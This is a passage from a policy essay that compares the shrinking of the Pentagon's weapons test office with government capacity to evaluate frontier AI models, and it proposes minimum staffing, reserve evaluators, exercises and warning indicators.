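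The office's coverage was thinnest on a new fast track for buying weapons, which skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 fast-track projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services would use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

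An outsider would have had trouble seeing any of this in the office's own publications. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) runs to about 350 pages and presents the year's changes as closer partnerships and less duplication. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the advocacy group POGO, the office had dropped the Army's new rifle from its list, yet the report still has an entry on it. The entry may describe tests from before the cut, but a reader who saw only the report's table of contents would think the office was still overseeing the rifle.

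On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, took 25 years of these reports off the public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to identify American weaknesses by combining unclassified details, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is plausible, but the law requires a version of each report that is safe to publish. Removing the reports also makes it harder for outsiders to compare the office's work before and after the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects Congress to make worse buying decisions without the reports.

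GAO has not found a weapon that reached troops with a fault the smaller office missed. Its warning rests largely on what the remaining staff told it, and they have reasons to want a larger office. The lack of known failures is not very reassuring, because barely a year had passed since the office shrank. After the cuts of the 1990s, the failures became obvious only in the following decade.

If failures occur, their cause will again be hard to establish. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would accept more "acquisition risk" to deliver weapons faster, so rushed schedules could produce the same faults as weak testing. According to Noury (2026), *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, the Pentagon also cut about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, a tenth of its civilian workforce, without assessing the effects. An investigator will need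 to know whether DOT&E tested for a particular fault, found it and told anyone.

### The case for a smaller office

Critics of the test offices reasonably argue that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers can all check the same weapon, and that each group may insist on its own data. The 2008 task force found that separate planning lengthened schedules and raised costs. It said that a rule barring operational testers from using developmental test data until DOT&E had approved the joint plan was a major impediment. The Army had merged its test commands and reported less duplication. GAO found that the 2025 reorganisation streamlined some processes.

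Weapons testing had problems long before Hegseth's order, and a larger test office had not solved them. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO's Shelby Oakley said the problems had persisted through many administrations over 35 years.

All this supports merging tests and sharing data, which takes people who know both kinds of testing, but it is much weaker support for a 76% cut in posts. A manager who wanted to remove duplicated work would first list what each post did and who else did it. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), by May 2026 the Pentagon had given GAO no justification for the reorganisation and had missed a congressional deadline for a report on its effects. The end of contractor support shows the danger of making cuts before checking what would be lost, since the contractor was running the only central store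 of test data.

Critics may also overestimate the delay. The EA-18G's repairs took six weeks, while the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to fix its suitability problems. More testing would not necessarily have prevented those problems, but a few weeks of testing can be worthwhile if it has even a small chance of finding such a problem early.

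### When Mythos appeared

The American response to Claude Mythos in April 2026 looks like relative loss. Experts had warned for more than a year that models would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Yet according to the Institute for Progress, the White House assembled a task force only after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to a hurried meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other vital services, still had no access to the model.

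CAISI had been doing roughly the same work with a small team while the models improved. It had not been cut as DOT&E was, although the White House removed CAISI's new director that month. Officials also knew less than they could have, because the government had too few experts to brief them often or in detail.

The think tank uses the episode to argue for a larger budget, which would have solved only part of the problem. More evaluators might have produced an earlier and more specific warning, but they could not have given CISA access to the model or made the White House plan its response in advance. Even with UK AISI's published findings on Mythos, American officials had to decide which banks and agencies to warn and what to tell them.

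### Faults credited to each institute

According to Transformer, the documents that developers published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. This difference does not by itself show that CAISI had lost its skill.

The difference in team size explains some of the gap. Suppose the documents list six faults found by UK AISI, and CAISI has a third of the staff and finds faults at the same rate per person. We would then expect CAISI to find two. If each find is independent of the others, CAISI would still find none about 14% of the time by chance.

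The documents also leave out an unknown amount of CAISI's work. CAISI tests some models in classified settings, and a fault it finds there may never appear in a public document. It stopped publishing its own assessments in June. Developers choose which outside findings to publish and how to divide them up, so a serious flaw found by one institute may count as much as a trivial one found by another. CAISI also spends time on Chinese models, and American developers have no reason to mention those findings.

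The change in CAISI's record is slightly more informative. In 2025 OpenAI publicly credited it with finding two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but a year later there were no such credits in these documents. Less testing, tighter secrecy or less attention from developers could explain the change. Giving both institutes the same model with the same planted faults would measure their skill far better than counting credits.

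### Rebuilding while the models change

A testing body can lose people in days, but replacing them takes much longer. If hiring and clearing an evaluator took a year and the leading model changed about every seven weeks, it would change about seven times before the new evaluator started work. That pace is plausible, since Anthropic alone announced or launched strong new models in April, June and twice in September 2026.

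| What has to happen | Time | Changes of the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E regains normal access to its data | 2 months | 1 |
| DOT&E goes from 30 posts to 45 | 3 months | 2 |
| The 2009 law's test director arrives | 9 months | 5 or 6 |
| A testing centre hires and clears an evaluator | 12 months | 7 |
| The new evaluator becomes fully productive | 18 months | 11 |

The last two rows are assumptions, with six months for learning the job. The other three are weapons cases, converted into AI time.

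Some of a test team's knowledge stays useful when a new model arrives. If each new model made 3% of the team's methods obsolete, 81% would still work after seven new models. At 10% per model, less than half would. The higher rate is more likely for attacks on safeguards than for knowledge of how viruses spread or how companies build their networks, because developers repair the safeguards.

DOT&E's partial recovery suggests that reversing a cut quickly is much easier than rebuilding later. Its managers could restore 15 posts within months, while the office still existed and many people who knew the work were probably available. The developmental test office had no such advantage after ten years. An administration that regrets a cut to its AI centre should therefore first try to rehire the people who left, then design a better organisation.

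### What carries over from weapons testing

Weapons programmes last for years and need ranges, aircraft and ships. Most AI tests are software, so a centre can copy its test suite to another building in an afternoon and repeat a test thousands of times. It can also hire people faster than the Pentagon can rebuild a range. Decaying physical facilities are therefore a much smaller worry for AI, except for secure computing and classified tests.

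AI also has private testers, so if a government centre shrinks, METR or a similar organisation can continue some of its work. But the Pentagon had an even larger private workforce, and its record shows the risks of depending on one. The Army employed 50% more test contractors in 2007 than in 1991 and still lost much of its own expertise. Some contracts from the late 1990s did not give the government the right to see contractors' test data. A government that pays a company to test AI models should secure the transcripts and test software in the contract, while it still has a choice of suppliers.

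The record of weapons testing applies best to AI evaluation where it concerns people and decisions, because problems of that kind can arise whatever an office tests. An office can lose small groups of specialists while its total headcount looks healthy, and managers can ignore good findings when a launch is close. A law can also create an office long before that office can do any work.

A decline in government capacity to evaluate AI would be harder to notice in two respects. Operational testers could see that developmental testing had weakened because they tested the same weapons again before the Pentagon fielded them in large numbers, but no separate organisation routinely repeats a government AI evaluation just before release. Also, while a soldier soon discovers that a radio doesn't work, an AI model's undetected ability to help make a weapon causes no complaints until somebody uses it.

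AI developers can often repair a model's safeguards within days of release, whereas the Pentagon has to refit every aircraft. Quick repairs limit the damage from a missed fault only if someone finds it soon after release, and they do not help with open models that people have already downloaded.

### Minimum staffing

Congress responded to the DOT&E cut by setting a loose minimum for the office's budget request. Section 904 of the defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to perform its duties and to pay for outside research support. The secretary decides, at least at first, how much is enough. Warren and her colleagues argue that the Pentagon is not meeting the requirement, but their only immediate remedy was a letter with 26 questions.

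A minimum number of staff is easier to enforce, but a minimum for total staff could protect the wrong people. DOT&E could have met one while it had nobody who understood electronic warfare. A better rule would set a minimum for each important skill. Three people each in machine learning, cyber security, biology, chemistry and statistics would make 15 posts. At $350,000 each, these would cost $5.25 million, just over half of the American centre's 2026 appropriation.

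If 30% of staff left each year and nobody replaced them, a centre with three people per skill would have about a 51% chance of losing everyone in at least one of the five skills within two years. The rule should therefore also require the centre to start hiring as soon as a skill falls to two people, and exempt those posts from hiring freezes. It should not fix the number of people per skill permanently, because a fixed number would not address relative loss. Congress could review the number every two years against the number of models and the time each one takes to test.

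Requiring an analysis before any large cut is a useful addition but a weak safeguard by itself. The law already barred the defence secretary from cutting civilian staff without an appropriate analysis of the effects, yet the Pentagon had no plan to assess its 2025 cuts.

### Reserve experts

The 2008 task force suggested using outside "red teams" to make up for shortages of experienced testers. AI centres can similarly borrow staff from other agencies, universities and non-profits, but only as a stopgap.

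A standing reserve would be more useful than a list of names compiled in an emergency. Training 20 people from universities, national laboratories and other agencies with the centre for ten days each a year would cost about $310,000 a year at the same rate per post. If half of them could come when a dangerous model appeared, a centre with fewer than 40 staff would gain ten evaluators who already had clearances and knew its software.

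Reservists can't replace permanent staff. Ten days a year is enough to keep up with the software but not to become good at elicitation, and their employers may need them in the same emergency. The centre would also have to exclude developers' employees, who are often the most skilled people.

### Exercises and early warnings

Regular exercises would show whether the reserve and the minimum staffing were working. Once or twice a year, a government could give its centre an unfamiliar model without notice, allow three weeks, and record when the centre produced its first usable result. An exercise based on the events of April 2026 should include CISA, the Treasury and some banks, because much of that failure happened outside the testing centre. Evaluators could also spend a day without a major contractor's systems. Such an exercise might have shown DOT&E that it depended on someone else's data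 store, before it lost access for two months.

Exercises take time from real evaluations, and staff may prepare for them too carefully. They work best as a check on a few routine measures that the centre records anyway. The weapons cases show which measures can fall well before anyone confirms a failure:

| Warning sign in weapons testing | Equivalent for an AI testing centre |
|---|---|
| Air Force test reports fell from 200 a year to 50 | Full evaluations a year, with transcripts that people have read |
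| Reliability engineers at one centre fell from 50 to 5 | People able to run each important test without help |
| Contractors rose from 20% to 50% of Air Force test staff | Share of tests that only a contractor can run |
| Air Force test spending fell from 9.8% to 7.3% of research, development and testing | Staff time and computing per major model |
| DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 fast-track projects | Share of major models tested before release |

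The last two rows would show relative loss even if nobody had left. A centre could improve any of these figures on paper, for example by calling a short test a full evaluation, so an outside auditor should occasionally check the records. The auditor should also publish the figures, because a shrinking organisation that controls the evidence can withdraw it, as the Pentagon did with its test reports. In the US, GAO is the obvious choice because it works for Congress.

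Somebody also has to respond when the figures fall. Defence officials could have seen most of the warning signs of the 1990s at the time. The Air Force, for example, knew how many reports it was writing. Congress could set thresholds in advance. For instance, if the centre tested fewer than half of the major models before release in two consecutive quarters, its director would have to explain why to the committees that fund it, which would hold a hearing within 60 days. This would not guarantee more money or staff, but members would have to discuss the decline while many of the experienced evaluators were still at the centre.
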